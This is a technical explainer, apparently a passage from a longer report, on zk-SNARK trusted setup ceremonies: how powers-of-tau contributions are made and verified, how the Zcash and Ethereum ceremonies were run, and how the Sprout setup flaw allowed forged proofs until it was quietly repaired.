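For example, the second participant receives the points 4G and 16G. They multiply the first by 9 and the second by 81, which gives 36G and 1296G. The second point equals 84G, because 1296 is 84 modulo 101. The participant never learns the number 36, because they cannot recover the 4 from 4G. The final string is the one for τ = 5 from the earlier examples.

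Suppose the first and third participants pool their secrets. Since 4 × 31 = 124, which is 23 modulo 101, they know that τ is 23 times the second participant's number, modulo 101. That number could be anything from 1 to 100, and each possibility gives a different τ, so they can't rule out any possible value of τ from their two secrets alone.

The two can also use the published points to search for the number that turns 4G into 36G. In the example, they would find it within 100 tries. On a real curve there are about 2²⁵⁵ candidates, and finding the right one means solving a discrete logarithm. The higher powers in the string give them more points to work with, but cryptographers assume the problem remains infeasible. The same holds for any other pair. The last participant produces the final string but has no advantage, because they know only their own factor.

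One honest erasure is enough because τ is the product of all the secrets. If the second participant erases the 9, nobody can calculate 4 × 9 × 31, even if the other two publish their numbers. It doesn't matter whether the honest participant comes first or last. If the number is really gone, someone who hacks or bribes this participant a year later can't recover it either.

### Checking a contribution

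A participant who wanted to know τ could ignore the string they received and publish a new one made from a single number of their own. To rule this out, the verifier checks three things about each contribution.

**The participant knows the number that links the new string to the old one.** The second participant publishes the point [9] along with the new string, and the verifier tests whether

e([36], G) = e([4], [9]).

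The participant also proves that they know the 9. *Snarky Ceremonies*, by Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, describes a method in which the participant hashes [9] to a point R, whose hidden number nobody knows, and publishes 9R. The verifier recomputes R and tests whether e(9R, G) = e(R, [9]). If R hides 58, for example, then 9R hides 522, which is 17 modulo 101, and the two sides are equal. The only known way to produce 9R is to multiply R by the secret.

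Suppose the third participant wants the final secret to be 6, so that they can forge proofs. They can publish 6G and 36G, but they must also show which number turned the old secret into 6. That number is 17, since 36 × 17 = 612, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 101. To find it, they would have to know that the old secret was 36.

**The points hide successive powers of one number.** The verifier could test every neighbouring pair with the equation from the first section, but this takes two pairings for each power. It is much cheaper to combine the tests. The verifier picks random numbers r₀, r₁, r₂, …, adds up the points with these weights, and tests whether

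e(r₀G + r₁[τ] + r₂[τ²] + …, [τ]) = e(r₀[τ] + r₁[τ²] + r₂[τ³] + …, G).

The second sum applies each weight to the next power of τ, so it should equal τ times the first sum. Two pairings are enough to check this for a list of any length.

The weights have to be random. For example, a string for τ = 5 with three powers should hide the numbers 5, 25 and 24, but a cheater publishes one that hides 5, 26 and 28. If all the weights are 1, the first sum is 1 + 5 + 26 = 32 and the second is 5 + 26 + 28 = 59. The false string passes because 32 × 5 = 160, which equals 59 modulo 101. The cheater can construct it without knowing τ, by adding G to the second power and [τ] − G to the third.

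With the weights 2, 7 and 3, the sums hide 14 and 74, and the false string fails because 14 × 5 is 70, not 74. A cheater who doesn't know the weights in advance would have to guess how to make the errors cancel, which is hopeless on a real curve. So if a program derives the weights from a hash, the hash must cover the whole new string.

**The number is not zero.** A participant who chooses s = 0 turns every point after G into the zero point, 0·G. Everyone then knows the secret is 0, and later contributions can't change it because any number times 0 is 0. Such a string passes the first two checks, since 0 = 36 × 0 and the powers of 0 are all 0. The verifier therefore has to reject any string in which [τ] is the zero point.

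An implementation must also check that every point belongs to the right group. *KZG10 Ceremony audit report*, a review of the code for Ethereum's ceremony, lists this check among the coordinator's duties. Some points on the curve lie outside the group that the proof system uses, and some of these give zero when a small number of copies are added together. A participant who multiplied such a point by s would reveal the remainder of s after division by that number.

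For each contribution, the transcript needs only the new [τ], the point [s] and the proof of knowledge, not every intermediate string. In the example, a later verifier follows the chain from 1 to 4, 36 and 5, then checks the powers only in the final string. During the ceremony, however, someone should check each full string before the next participant starts, because otherwise everyone after a faulty contribution would be working on a faulty string.

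This checking was slow in the original protocol. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) cites the protocol designers' figure of 55 minutes to verify one update for a circuit with 2²¹ (about two million) multiplications. The designers left verification to the coordinator and anyone else who chose to do it. Baghery argues that either every user or every participant should verify the final SRS, and describes a batched method that makes this practical for large ceremonies. If the batched check fails, a recursive version helps find the participant responsible.

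### Phase 2 for Groth16

PLONK and other universal systems can use the result of a powers-of-tau ceremony directly. For Groth16, each participant in phase 1 draws three numbers instead of one, for τ, α and β, so the string also contains points for α and β times the powers of τ.

When phase 1 is over, the organiser adds these points together with the circuit's coefficients and obtains, for each private value, the point

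[βuᵢ(τ) + αvᵢ(τ) + wᵢ(τ)].

The organiser computes the points [τⁱt(τ)] for the quotient in a similar way. This computation uses no secret, so anyone can repeat it. The resulting string has δ = 1 and is the starting point for phase 2.

Each phase 2 participant draws a random number d, multiplies [δ] by d, and divides all the other points by d. Phase 2 therefore randomises only δ. A participant can divide a whole bundle by d with one point multiplication, but changing α would mean changing one term inside the hidden sum, and nobody can separate the terms. So τ, α and β must be final before phase 2 starts.

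The small circuit from the first section had α = 7 and β = 11. It has one multiplication, so the bundles for its two private factors start as 11G and 7G. Let two participants draw the numbers 3 and 68:

1. The first participant changes δ from 1 to 3. Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 34, so the bundles become 71G and 36G.
2. The second participant changes δ to 3 × 68 = 204, or 2 modulo 101. Dividing by 68 is the same as multiplying by 52, so the bundles become 56G and 54G.

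These values are correct for δ = 2, since 56 × 2 leaves a remainder of 11 and 54 × 2 leaves a remainder of 7. The verifier uses pairings to run this test on the hidden numbers, much as in Fuchsbauer's check of a finished SRS, and can again combine all the tests with random weights. Each participant also proves that they know their d, and the verifier confirms that δ is not zero.

If nobody contributes to phase 2, δ stays at 1, and anyone can forge proofs by the method that zkSecurity demonstrated.

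### Does a ceremony need a public random value at the end?

The last participant sees the current string before choosing their number, so they can influence the result. Early protocols prevented this by having all participants commit to their numbers in advance. This meant the organiser had to know every participant at the start, and everyone had to stay available until the end.

Bowe, Gabizon and Miers (2017) removed the commitments in *Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model*. Their protocol instead ends each phase with a value from a random beacon, a public source of numbers that nobody can predict or control. The organiser applies this value like one more contribution. If it were 6, the example string would go from (5, 25) to (30, 92). Pruden and Matlala (2021) explain that organisers no longer had to select contributors in advance, and participants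 didn't always have to be online.

A beacon adds no secrecy, because everyone can read its value. If all three participants colluded and knew that τ was 5, they would also know that it became 30. So Wang and colleagues are wrong to say that a secure beacon protects the setup even if all the participants are malicious.

*Randomness Beacon* (Bowe, 2018) suggests creating a beacon by announcing the number of a future Bitcoin block and, once the block exists, hashing it 2⁴⁰ times in a row (about a trillion). Using many computers at once doesn't speed this up, so a miner who wants to steer the result can't tell in time which block would help. A hash of the transcript would be unsuitable because the last participant could calculate it before deciding on a contribution. The organiser should publicise the choice of beacon widely beforehand, because otherwise they could prepare several and pick the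 most convenient one.

Bowe also suspected that a completely insecure beacon "may not even matter", but hadn't had time to write a proof. In 2021, Kohlweiss and colleagues proved this for Groth16. They kept nearly all of the 2017 protocol, removed the beacon, and showed that nobody can forge proofs as long as each phase had at least one honest participant.

Without a beacon, the last participant can still bias the string by trying numbers until the published point [τ] has a pattern they like. Making it begin with twenty zero bits, for example, takes about a million tries. The final τ is then no longer uniformly random, although earlier researchers had tried to guarantee that it would be.

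The bias doesn't help anyone learn τ, because anyone who could exploit it could also recover the secret of a random string, which the setup already assumes nobody can do. If some secrets were easy to recover from their strings, the last participant could try different numbers until the final string had an easy secret, recover it, and divide by their own number to get the product of everyone else's secrets. But anyone could do the same with a random string, by multiplying its secret by numbers of their choice until the result was easy to recover, then dividing those numbers out.

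Kohlweiss and colleagues make a similar argument about forged proofs. They place an unsolved discrete logarithm problem in the honest participant's contribution, and show that they could use a successful forger to solve it. To do this, they extract the numbers that the dishonest participants added from the proofs of knowledge. The argument rests on the idealised assumptions that the hash is a perfectly random function and that a forger makes new points only by combining points they have already seen.

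An organiser can therefore leave the beacon out. Including one doesn't weaken security, since the proof by Kohlweiss and colleagues also covers ceremonies with a beacon, treating it as another malicious participant. But it adds a step for verifiers to check and a choice that sceptics can dispute. An organiser who leaves it out shouldn't use the final string as a source of random bits for anything else.

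### Fixed or open participation

With a fixed list, everyone knows in advance whom they must trust, and the organiser can plan the schedule. But people outside the list have no way to protect themselves. With open participation, someone who trusts nobody else can add their own number. Opening the ceremony doesn't endanger the result, because dishonest participants can waste time, but even a thousand of them can't undo one honest contribution.

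Open ceremonies became practical with the 2017 protocol. Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol* says Zcash's first protocol could not scale beyond a handful of participants. In the 2017 protocol, each participant joins, contributes once and leaves.

A long list of participants doesn't prove that many people took part, because an organiser could invent most of the names. Buterin recommends that all participants post their correctness proofs in a public place they control, such as a personal website. Someone could still falsely claim another person's contribution, but Buterin considers this unimportant because a person who would lie about taking part would also lie about erasing a secret. For a setup among a few parties who distrust each other, including one participant from each side provides more assurance than including thousands of strangers.

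### A coordinator or a blockchain

In most ceremonies, a coordinator registers the participants, passes the string from one to the next, and keeps the record. The coordinator doesn't learn anyone's secret and can't alter a contribution unnoticed if others check the transcript. But the coordinator can turn people away or lose the files.

*Powers-of-Tau to the People* (Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2022) replaces the coordinator with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract stores the current string, runs the three checks on new contributions, and rejects any that fail even one. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can take part, and the ceremony can stay open indefinitely.

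The strings must be short because every computer in the network processes them. Nikolaenko and Ragsdale put the limit on Ethereum at 64 KB, or 1,024 powers. At the time, a contribution cost about $7 for 8 powers and $400 for 1,024. Checking the successive powers was the most expensive part of verification.

*Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) reduces this cost by having the contract check only the proof of knowledge. The contract accepts the update unless somebody submits a short proof that the powers are inconsistent, in which case it returns to the last valid string. This raises the limit to 2¹⁵ powers, but it works only if someone checks the updates and is ready to challenge invalid ones. In a second version, an operator collects many contributions outside the blockchain and submits them as a single update with a proof of three points. The participants don't have to trust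 the operator.

A setup with 2¹⁵ powers is enough to commit to the large weight matrix from the earlier example row by row, but not in one piece. A large ceremony therefore still needs ordinary servers for its files, though the organiser can put a hash of each contribution on a blockchain or in another public log so that nobody can change the record unnoticed.

### One at a time or in parallel

Participants have to contribute one after another because two separate strings can't be merged. If one participant publishes the powers of *a* and another publishes the powers of *b*, making a string for *ab* would require multiplying the hidden numbers and getting points back, which nobody can do. If each contribution takes a day, 30 participants need a month.

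Some protocols have participants work at the same time, but require more from each. Wang and colleagues list a 2022 protocol whose number of rounds grows only with the square root of the number of participants. It still needs just one honest participant, but everyone has to take part in multiple rounds instead of contributing once.

Fully asynchronous protocols set no time limits. Nobody can distinguish a slow participant from one who has left, so the others must be able to finish without the silent ones. These protocols generally work only if fewer than a third of the participants are dishonest. That would not suit rivals, each of whom wants to be safe even if all the others collude. A sequential ceremony with deadlines is slower but gives them this protection.

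### An existing phase 1 or a fresh start

A new project can take the latest string from an existing ceremony and add to it. The project benefits from every honest participant so far and loses nothing if some of them were dishonest. Perpetual Powers of Tau exists for this purpose. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team that maintains it, says in its *Retrospective* (2025) that anyone who doubts the earlier participants can make their own contribution before using the result.

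Someone who contributes to the ceremony has less to check. The security proof by Kohlweiss and colleagues doesn't depend on where the chain of contributions began, so a participant who trusts their own contribution can start verifying there. They still have to check that the final string is well formed. People who didn't contribute have to verify a longer part of the chain, one that includes a contributor they trust.

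PSE says that a participant in Perpetual Powers of Tau, a large phase 1 ceremony, has to handle files of about 100 GB and rent a server big enough to process them. For a time, one team member ran the ceremony by hand, which caused difficulties when that person left. An organiser should therefore write down every procedure and keep independent copies of the files.

The organiser has to start from scratch if the proof system uses a different curve, needs more powers than the existing string has, or needs a different kind of string, such as the multilinear one in the system by Liang, Li and colleagues. Otherwise, reusing phase 1 and adding one contribution from each interested party takes less work and is at least as secure. For Groth16, the organiser can then concentrate on phase 2.

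### Dropouts and bad contributions

In Zcash's first protocol, one participant who disappeared between rounds could stop the ceremony. A sequential ceremony can continue without them, because each contribution depends only on the last accepted string. The organiser gives every participant a deadline. If a contribution is late or fails a check, the organiser discards it and sends the last accepted string to the next person.

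Suppose the second participant in the example disappears. The third participant then receives the string for 4 instead of 36 and turns it into the string for 4 × 31 = 124, which reduces to 23 and has the square 24. The setup is still secure without the 9, as long as the first or third participant is honest.

Because only one participant is active at a time, everyone can see who caused a failure, and the organiser can exclude that person or move them to the end of the queue. A participant might withdraw on purpose after seeing what their contribution would produce, then return with a different number. This is the same kind of bias as before, but it doesn't help them forge proofs.

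Organisers can abuse deadlines and rejections to keep out people they don't want. They should publish the queue, the time limits and a reason for every rejection, along with a hash of each rejected file. A rejected participant can then release the file, and others can run the checks on it.

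## How the Zcash, Ethereum and other ceremonies were run

Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide who pays whom and how much, held what may have been the first ceremony in October 2016, days before its launch. Each hidden payment comes with a SNARK showing that it creates no new money. Someone with the setup secret could forge this proof and create coins without anyone noticing. Zcash held a second ceremony for an upgrade, and the Ethereum community later ran two, one with very large files and one with very many participants.

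### Zcash Sprout, 2016

Six people took part in the ceremony for Sprout, the first version of Zcash, including Zooko Wilcox, the head of the company behind the currency. He explains in Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* that he picked the other five because he trusted them. They included an employee of the security firm NCC Group and Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had publicly doubted the ceremony. Wilcox used false names for three of the five, even with the other participants, so that an eavesdropper wouldn't know whom to attack. Wang and colleagues list the whistleblower Edward Snowden among the six.

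Each participant bought a new computer, took out its wifi and Bluetooth parts before switching it on, and never connected it to a network. A second computer exchanged data with the other participants, and write-once DVDs carried the data between the two machines so that an intruder couldn't erase the traces of an attack. The company published a chain of hashes of all the messages and timestamped it in the Bitcoin blockchain. It kept the date, the names and the software secret until the ceremony was over.

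Todd kept a diary of the weekend. He rented a car in Vancouver, put the computer in a cardboard box lined with aluminium foil, and drove it around the empty interior of British Columbia, where he would notice anyone following him. The protocol required a commitment from him, then three turns of about 30, 90 and 15 minutes, but he had to guard the secret all weekend. On Sunday morning he overslept with his phone off, and the other five waited an hour and a half for him.

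The Sprout ceremony took two days, as Wang and colleagues state in their table, though their text says six. Todd made his commitment on the morning of 22 October and uploaded his last disc on the 23rd. *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*, written for IEEE Spectrum by a journalist who sat in Wilcox's hotel room, also describes two days of relaying data. A copy of Zcash's parameter page on the site of Bitzec, a related currency, gives 21 to 23 October, which is consistent with two days if the first day was spent on shopping and preparation. Each participant handled about 7 GB.

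Bryan Ford, a computer scientist in Lausanne, criticized the secrecy. He told the journalist that only the secret numbers should need protection, and that something was wrong if anything else did. During the ceremony, the journalist's phone began playing audio from the participants' video call, although the phone had not joined it. Nobody had explained this by the time the article appeared. Eran Tromer, a co-inventor of the Zcash protocol who has stolen keys by recording the noises computers make, thought it extremely unlikely that a phone lying a few feet away had picked up anything useful.

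Todd's more serious objection was that all six computers ran the same software, and he knew of nobody who had independently checked how the company built the discs. Until someone did, he wrote, the ceremony was "a bunch of crypto hocus pocus that means nothing." A Zcash developer replied on Hacker News that anyone could rebuild the software from its public code and find a fault afterwards. Todd later withdrew his diary until he had answers about the builds. Wilcox admitted that the six participants could have colluded and staged the event for the cameras. None of them knew that the parameters already had a flaw, which came from the published protocol rather than from anything the participants did.

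### Zcash Sapling, 2017–2018

Zcash used the new two-phase protocol for its next version, Sapling. Phase 1 ran from November 2017 to April 2018 and received 87 contributions. *Conclusion of the Powers of Tau Ceremony* (Bowe and Davies, 2018) reports that its output served circuits of up to 2²¹ multiplications. Phase 2 ran from May to early August 2018. Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* reports "over 90" contributions, and Wang and colleagues count 91.

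In the Sapling ceremony, a participant handled 1.1 GB and computed for 2.5 hours in phase 1, and handled 741 MB and computed for 40 minutes in phase 2. The whole ceremony took nine months. Wang and colleagues write that Sapling took only 2.5 hours while Sprout took six days, but this compares one participant's turn in Sapling with the entire Sprout ceremony.

Anyone could join phase 2 by sending an email, and Electric Coin Company's *Announcing the Sapling MPC* put no restrictions on how participants did their part. The company acknowledged that precautions had varied little among Sprout's participants, because a single failure could have stopped the protocol. Sapling's participants could experiment, and two of them, Ryan Pierce and Andrew Miller, who had also taken part in Sprout, took radioactive material up in a plane and used its decay to seed their random number generator. Filippo Valsorda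 rewrote the phase 1 program in another programming language, and several others used his version.

*Powers of Tau Operational Writeup*, by str4d, describes how one participant tried to prove that the software wasn't malicious. They ran the phase 1 program twice, submitted one result at random, and published the other so that people could check it. A malicious program would have had an even chance of being caught. But the participant hadn't realized that the program also mixed in random numbers from the operating system, which meant nobody could reproduce the published run from the participant's own input. To be tested this way, software needs a mode in which the participant supplies all the randomness.

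In phase 2, the program also printed a hash of each contribution. Participants could later run the public verifier and look for their hash in its output. This let them confirm that the final parameters included their secret without trusting the company, which still hosted phase 2 and scheduled the contributions.

### The Perpetual Powers of Tau, since 2019

The Perpetual Powers of Tau is a phase 1 ceremony with no end date. It began in 2019 for Semaphore, a system for anonymous proofs of membership. Its organisers wanted a string long enough for almost any project, and the string supports circuits of up to 2²⁸ constraints, 128 times Sapling's limit. Wang and colleagues report that a participant downloads 97 GB, computes for about a day on a fast machine and uploads 49 GB. PSE counted 85 contributors by January 2025.

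These 85 turns took less than three months of computing in total, spread over more than five years. The obstacle was more likely the effort required of participants, and perhaps of the coordinator, since there was no shortage of time.

Large files also make precautions harder, because a participant who rents a server to process them has to trust the hosting company, which could in principle read the secret from memory. If most participants rented from the same few companies, their contributions would be less independent than they appear.

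A project that builds on the ceremony benefits only from the contributions made before it took its copy. The exchange Loopring started its phase 2 from the 11th contribution, Tornado Cash from the 30th, and 16 of the ceremonies in the survey by Wang and colleagues from the 54th. The 74 later contributions do not make Loopring's setup any more secure. An auditor should ask which contribution a proof's SRS came from, and whether the project then added its own contributions.

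Wang and colleagues mainly criticize the reliance on one coordinator, who orders and checks the contributions and usually also picks the random beacon. They worry that the coordinator could bias the result, but Kohlweiss and colleagues proved that such bias doesn't help a forger. PSE has ended active development but promises to keep the archive and coordinate new contributions on request.

### Ethereum's KZG ceremony, 2023

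Ethereum needed a KZG setup for an upgrade that gave the networks built on top of it cheaper data storage. The ceremony's organisers wanted as many participants as possible. People visited a web page, signed in with an Ethereum address or a GitHub account, and let their browser generate a secret, compute the contribution and discard the secret. Each contribution involved 7.21 MB of data and took about three minutes, according to Wang and colleagues. The ceremony collected 141,416 contributions.

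From 1 to 16 April 2023, the organisers reserved the ceremony for people whose contributions didn't fit the normal procedure. The Ethereum Foundation's *KZG Special Contributions* (2023) gives two reasons. Someone who computes on an isolated machine and then destroys it is unlikely to have had the secret stolen by an intruder. A malicious organiser would also struggle to fake or recruit a whole group of people with real reputations who document what they did. One contribution took its randomness from a satellite, and others from a lava lamp or biscuits scattered on the floor.

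Before the ceremony, the organisers paid for a security review. Sigma Prime's *KZG Powers Of Tau Ceremony Review* (2023) found 15 problems in the coordinator's program and the web page, one of them critical. The coordinator was supposed to reject any contribution with the secret 0, which it checked for by comparing the submitted point with the standard code for the zero point. A row of plain zeros would have passed this check because it differs from the standard code. It isn't a valid code for any point, but the program ignored its library's error message and treated it as the zero point. One participant could therefore have ruined the string for good. The developers fixed the mistake, and Sigma Prime confirmed the fix.

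### Large strings and few participants

The figures in this table come from Wang and colleagues. Where a ceremony had several circuits, the data and time figures are for one contribution to all of them.

| Ceremony | Data per participant | Time per participant | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum KZG | 7.21 MB | 3 minutes | 141,416 |
| Tornado Cash, phase 2 | 10.6 MB | 3 seconds | 1,114 |
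| Zcash Sapling, phase 2 | 741 MB | 40 minutes | 91 |
| Zcash Sapling, phase 1 | 1.1 GB | 2.5 hours | 87 |
| Aztec Ignition | 5.71 GB | 3.3 hours | 176 |
| Zcash Sprout | 7 GB | 2 days | 6 |
| Filecoin, phase 1 | 77 GB | 3 hours | 19 |
| Perpetual Powers of Tau | 97 GB | 24 hours | 80 |
| DeGate, phase 2 | 370 GB | 14 hours | 5 |

Large files seem to rule out large numbers of contributions. Every ceremony in the survey with more than 1,000 contributions used a file smaller than 3 GB, and none with a file larger than 50 GB had more than 80. This is partly because participants take turns. At a day each, Ethereum's 141,416 contributions would have taken 387 years. Small files don't guarantee many contributions, since some ceremonies with files under 20 MB had fewer than 20.

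Proofs about AI models need long reference strings. Ethereum's 7.21 MB can hold at most 150,000 points of 48 bytes each, far fewer than the 2²⁸ powers needed for a large weight matrix. A developer who wants to commit to such a matrix in one piece has to rely on a ceremony with dozens of contributors. Committing row by row allows the developer to use a much smaller ceremony with more contributors, but requires many more commitments.

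A new ceremony for KZG-based proofs would be easier to join than the Perpetual Powers of Tau because each participant would download a sixth as much data. The Perpetual Powers of Tau string is larger because it also has to serve Groth16. It holds 2 × 2²⁸ powers of τ and another 2²⁸ points each for α and β, which take up 69 GB at 64 bytes per point. Another 2²⁸ points in the second curve group, each twice as long, add 34 GB. The total of 103 GB roughly matches the reported size. KZG alone needs 2²⁸ points in the first group, which take up 17 GB, and almost nothing in the second.

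### What the survey of ceremonies found

Wang and colleagues searched for every ceremony that had produced a powers-of-tau string and judged them by five properties. A good ceremony should be:

- available, meaning that it runs long enough for everyone to contribute and that attackers can't block it
- decentralised, with no central coordinator
- open to anyone who wants to take part
- persistent, so that people can still check or extend its published files years later
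- transparent about its protocol, procedures, operators and contributors, in enough detail for an outsider to write their own software for it.

None of the ceremonies had all five. They most often lacked decentralisation, which is probably the least harmful gap because a coordinator never learns the secrets. A missing transcript is worse for later auditors, who can't confirm without it that anyone they trust contributed. Wang and colleagues mark 15 of the 39 entries in their table as lacking a complete public transcript.

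Some of those transcripts do exist, though experts who looked for them couldn't find them. When L2BEAT, a site that assesses the risks of networks built on Ethereum, described the transcript of Celo's Plumo ceremony as unavailable, a reader replied with a link to the files and a program to check them. The same reader then found the transcripts of three ceremonies by the blockchain company Aleo. All four are among the 15.

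Even the number of participants can be uncertain. Wang and colleagues give 146 contributions for Aleo's universal setup and 111 for Plumo. *Trusted setup*, a documentation page from Linea, a network that uses both, gives 106 and 55. The counts may cover different phases or rounds, so counting the contributions in the transcript is safer than relying on either source.

The survey's total of more than 40 also counts some reused setups, so the number of separate ceremonies is somewhat smaller. The entry for Axiom describes a conversion of the Perpetual Powers of Tau, and the figures for zkSync are identical to those for Aztec Ignition.

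### L2BEAT's grades

L2BEAT has turned similar concerns into a grading scheme. A setup gets yellow if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The organisers have published every contribution, and outsiders can verify the final output.
2. The participants' software is open source.
3. There were at least 30 contributions.
4. The organisers announced the ceremony publicly and let the public take part.
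5. They have published an identifier for each participant, such as an email address or a GitHub name.

A setup that also has at least 150 contributions gets green, and one that misses any condition for yellow gets red. In its first round, L2BEAT graded Risc0 and Aztec Ignition green, SP1 red, and Polygon's zkEVM, which uses 55 contributions to the Perpetual Powers of Tau, yellow. Plumo got red because its transcript was supposedly missing. L2BEAT has since made a minimum standard for trusted setups a requirement for Stage 1, a rating that users of these networks watch closely.

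A chain of proofs is only as good as its weakest setup, so a single ceremony can limit the grade L2BEAT gives the whole chain. Linea's prover uses three curves and so relies on three ceremonies: Aztec Ignition with 176 participants, Aleo's with 106 and Plumo with 55. By L2BEAT's criteria, this chain of proofs can get a yellow grade at best.

L2BEAT admits that the limits of 30 and 150 are somewhat arbitrary. The conditions about published files and identifiers are more useful, because they let people find out who took part. The ratings are also from the viewpoint of an outsider who knows none of the participants. If eight rival AI developers ran a setup and each contributed, L2BEAT would rate it red, even though each developer could rely on its own contribution.

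### What the number of contributors shows

NCC Group's *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* argues that having more contributors makes it more likely that at least one was honest and kept their secret safe. The size of this benefit depends on whether contributors can fail independently.

A ceremony can have more contributions than contributors. In the ceremony for Zkopru, a payment system on Ethereum, 5,147 contributions came from 369 individuals, according to PSE's *Zkopru Trusted Setup Completed* (2021). Most people contributed to many of the 16 circuits. The 141,416 contributions to Ethereum's own ceremony came from accounts, and one person can own several.

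Second, real and honest people can all fail together if they use the same software. Suppose seven people contribute independently, and an attacker has an even chance of getting each person's secret. The attacker gets all seven with probability (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the program they share has a bug that leaks every secret. The total risk becomes

1% + 99% × 0.8% ≈ 1.8%.

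Ten thousand more contributors would reduce the 0.8% to practically nothing, but the 1% would remain.

Adding a second program helps more than adding people. Suppose the second program has an independent 1% chance of a fatal bug, and four of the seven people use one program while three use the other. The total risk falls to 0.96%. Under these assumptions, seven people with two programs are slightly safer than ten thousand with one. With ten people on each program, the risk is about 0.01%, mostly from the chance that both programs are faulty. The real probabilities are unknown, and two programs are rarely fully independent, because their developers may use the same libraries or copy the same mistake from a specification.

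Ethereum's ceremony had ten different implementations, but most contributions probably came from the same code, since PSE credits its web page with attracting 140,000 participants. Those participants also trusted the site to send their browsers the published program unaltered. The far fewer people who used other programs or took part in the special period therefore contributed a large share of the ceremony's security.

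### What each precaution protects against

Using several independently written programs protects against a bug or a hidden backdoor in one of them, but it doesn't help a participant whose computer is under someone else's control.

An air-gapped computer, which has no connection to any network, keeps intruders from reaching the secret remotely or sending it out. Data still has to get in, and Wilcox acknowledged that Sprout's discs replaced the network risk with the risk that a maliciously written disc might exploit the DVD drive. An air gap also can't protect a predictable secret. If a faulty program could generate only 2⁴⁰ different numbers, an attacker could try each one and compare the result with the point [s] in the public transcript, without access to the machine.

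Participants destroy their hardware so that nobody can recover the secret from it. Sprout's computers had no hard drives and were meant to hold the secret only in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. But malicious software might have saved a copy on another chip and failed to send it out. Todd took his laptop apart and burned the electronics black with a propane torch, because even a broken memory chip can be readable.

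Destroying a computer also destroys the evidence of any attack on it. Todd therefore argued that some participants should destroy their computers, while others, starting with those most likely to have been attacked, should keep theirs for investigators. Keeping a computer could expose that participant's secret, but the ceremony is safe as long as at least one of the destroyed machines had not been compromised.

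Buying a computer with cash from a randomly chosen shop protects a participant against someone who would tamper with their machine in advance, since an attacker can't tamper with every shop's stock. It doesn't protect against a weakness the manufacturer built into every unit, so participants should also use different makes. Spreading participants across countries makes it harder for one government or group of burglars to reach them all. Todd chose Canada partly because he knew other participants were in the United States.

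Recordings help outsiders judge whether a participant did what they claimed, but a camera or microphone next to the computer can pick up faint sounds and magnetic signals that depend on the secret. Todd filmed most of his trip, but he switched off the cameras and put his phone away when the program asked him to type random text for the secret.

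## How setups have failed and how to check a finished one

The two best-documented failures of trusted setups came from mistakes in the setup procedure, not leaked secrets, so the precautions in the last section would not have prevented them. In Zcash's Sprout ceremony, the participants followed a published scheme that mistakenly required them to produce certain points. In February 2026, two smaller projects, Veil Cash and FoomCash, turned out to have skipped phase 2. In both cases, an outsider could forge proofs even if every participant had been honest.

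### The extra points in Sprout

Sprout used a variant of Pinocchio, a proof system older than Groth16. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2013) described the variant in an appendix to *Succinct Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge for a von Neumann Architecture*.

As in Groth16, the verifier computes a point P from the public values, and the prover supplies points that carry the private ones. One of these points, A, carries the private left inputs. The verifier's main equations use only the sum P + A, so a cheating prover might change a public value, which changes P, and adjust A to keep the sum the same.

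Another secret number, here called μ, was supposed to prevent this. The prover has to supply a second point, A′, and the verifier uses a pairing to check that A′ = μA. Since nobody knows μ, the prover can only build A′ from points that the setup has multiplied by μ. The setup should publish such points only for private values, but the procedure in the appendix also included them for public values.

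Vac's *The infinite inflation glitch*, a forum post from a research group, sets out the forgery. Let Kᵢ be the point that represents the i-th public value. The forger starts with a valid proof for the public values x₁, x₂, … and wants one for y₁, y₂, … instead. They replace A and A′ with

A + Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)Kᵢ and A′ + Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)·μKᵢ,

and leave the rest of the proof alone. The change in A cancels the change in P, and the extra points μKᵢ make A′ match.

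For example, suppose there is one public value, with K = 9G and μ = 7, again modulo 101. The true value is 12, so P is 108G, or 7G. The honest proof has A = 20G and A′ = 140G, or 39G, and P + A is 27G. If the forger changes the public value to 13, P becomes 117G, or 16G. They subtract K from A, which gives 11G, so P + A is still 27G. Without needing to know μ, they also subtract the extra point μK = 63G from A′, which gives −24G, or 77G. The check passes because 7 × 11 = 77.

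Gabizon (2019) explains in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* that one valid proof is enough to make a proof for any other public input. A forger could have created coins in Zcash by making an ordinary payment and altering the public values of its proof.

Most users never received the extra points, because honest provers don't need them and the software library that Zcash used left them out of its parameter files. But the points were in the ceremony's public transcript, and anyone who downloaded it could have used them to counterfeit coins. Checking the transcript would not have revealed the problem, because the participants had computed exactly what the protocol prescribed.

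Experts missed the mistake for years. Electric Coin Company (2019) says the scheme had no security proof of its own and relied mainly on its similarity to Pinocchio, which had one. In 2015, Bryan Parno of Microsoft Research found a different error in the paper that described the scheme. Zcash's cryptographers tried to write a proof for the scheme but didn't notice the extra points. Other researchers and programmers copied the points. For example, Fuchsbauer included them in one of the schemes in his work on malicious setups, and the developers of snarkjs copied them too. Gabizon later proved that the scheme is secure without the extra points, in an idealised model and under a condition on the circuit's polynomials.

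### A secret repair

Ariel Gabizon, who worked for the Zcash company, found the flaw on 1 March 2018, the night before he was due to present the ceremony's protocol at a workshop. He told his colleague Sean Bowe, and the two told Zooko Wilcox, who had the chief technology officer, Nathan Wilcox, delete the transcript from the company's site. According to Electric Coin Company, only these four people knew about the flaw until Zcash had fixed it.

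The company told everyone else it had deleted the transcript by accident. It has since admitted that this was a cover story, though Vac still describes the deletion as accidental.

Gabizon suggested an emergency upgrade with new parameters. Bowe suggested hiding the repair in Sapling, an upgrade already planned, by moving the old Sprout payments to Groth16 with parameters from the new ceremony. The four chose Bowe's plan, and Sapling went live on 28 October 2018. In November, Bowe reconstructed the transcript from the DVDs that the Sprout participants had kept, and published it again.

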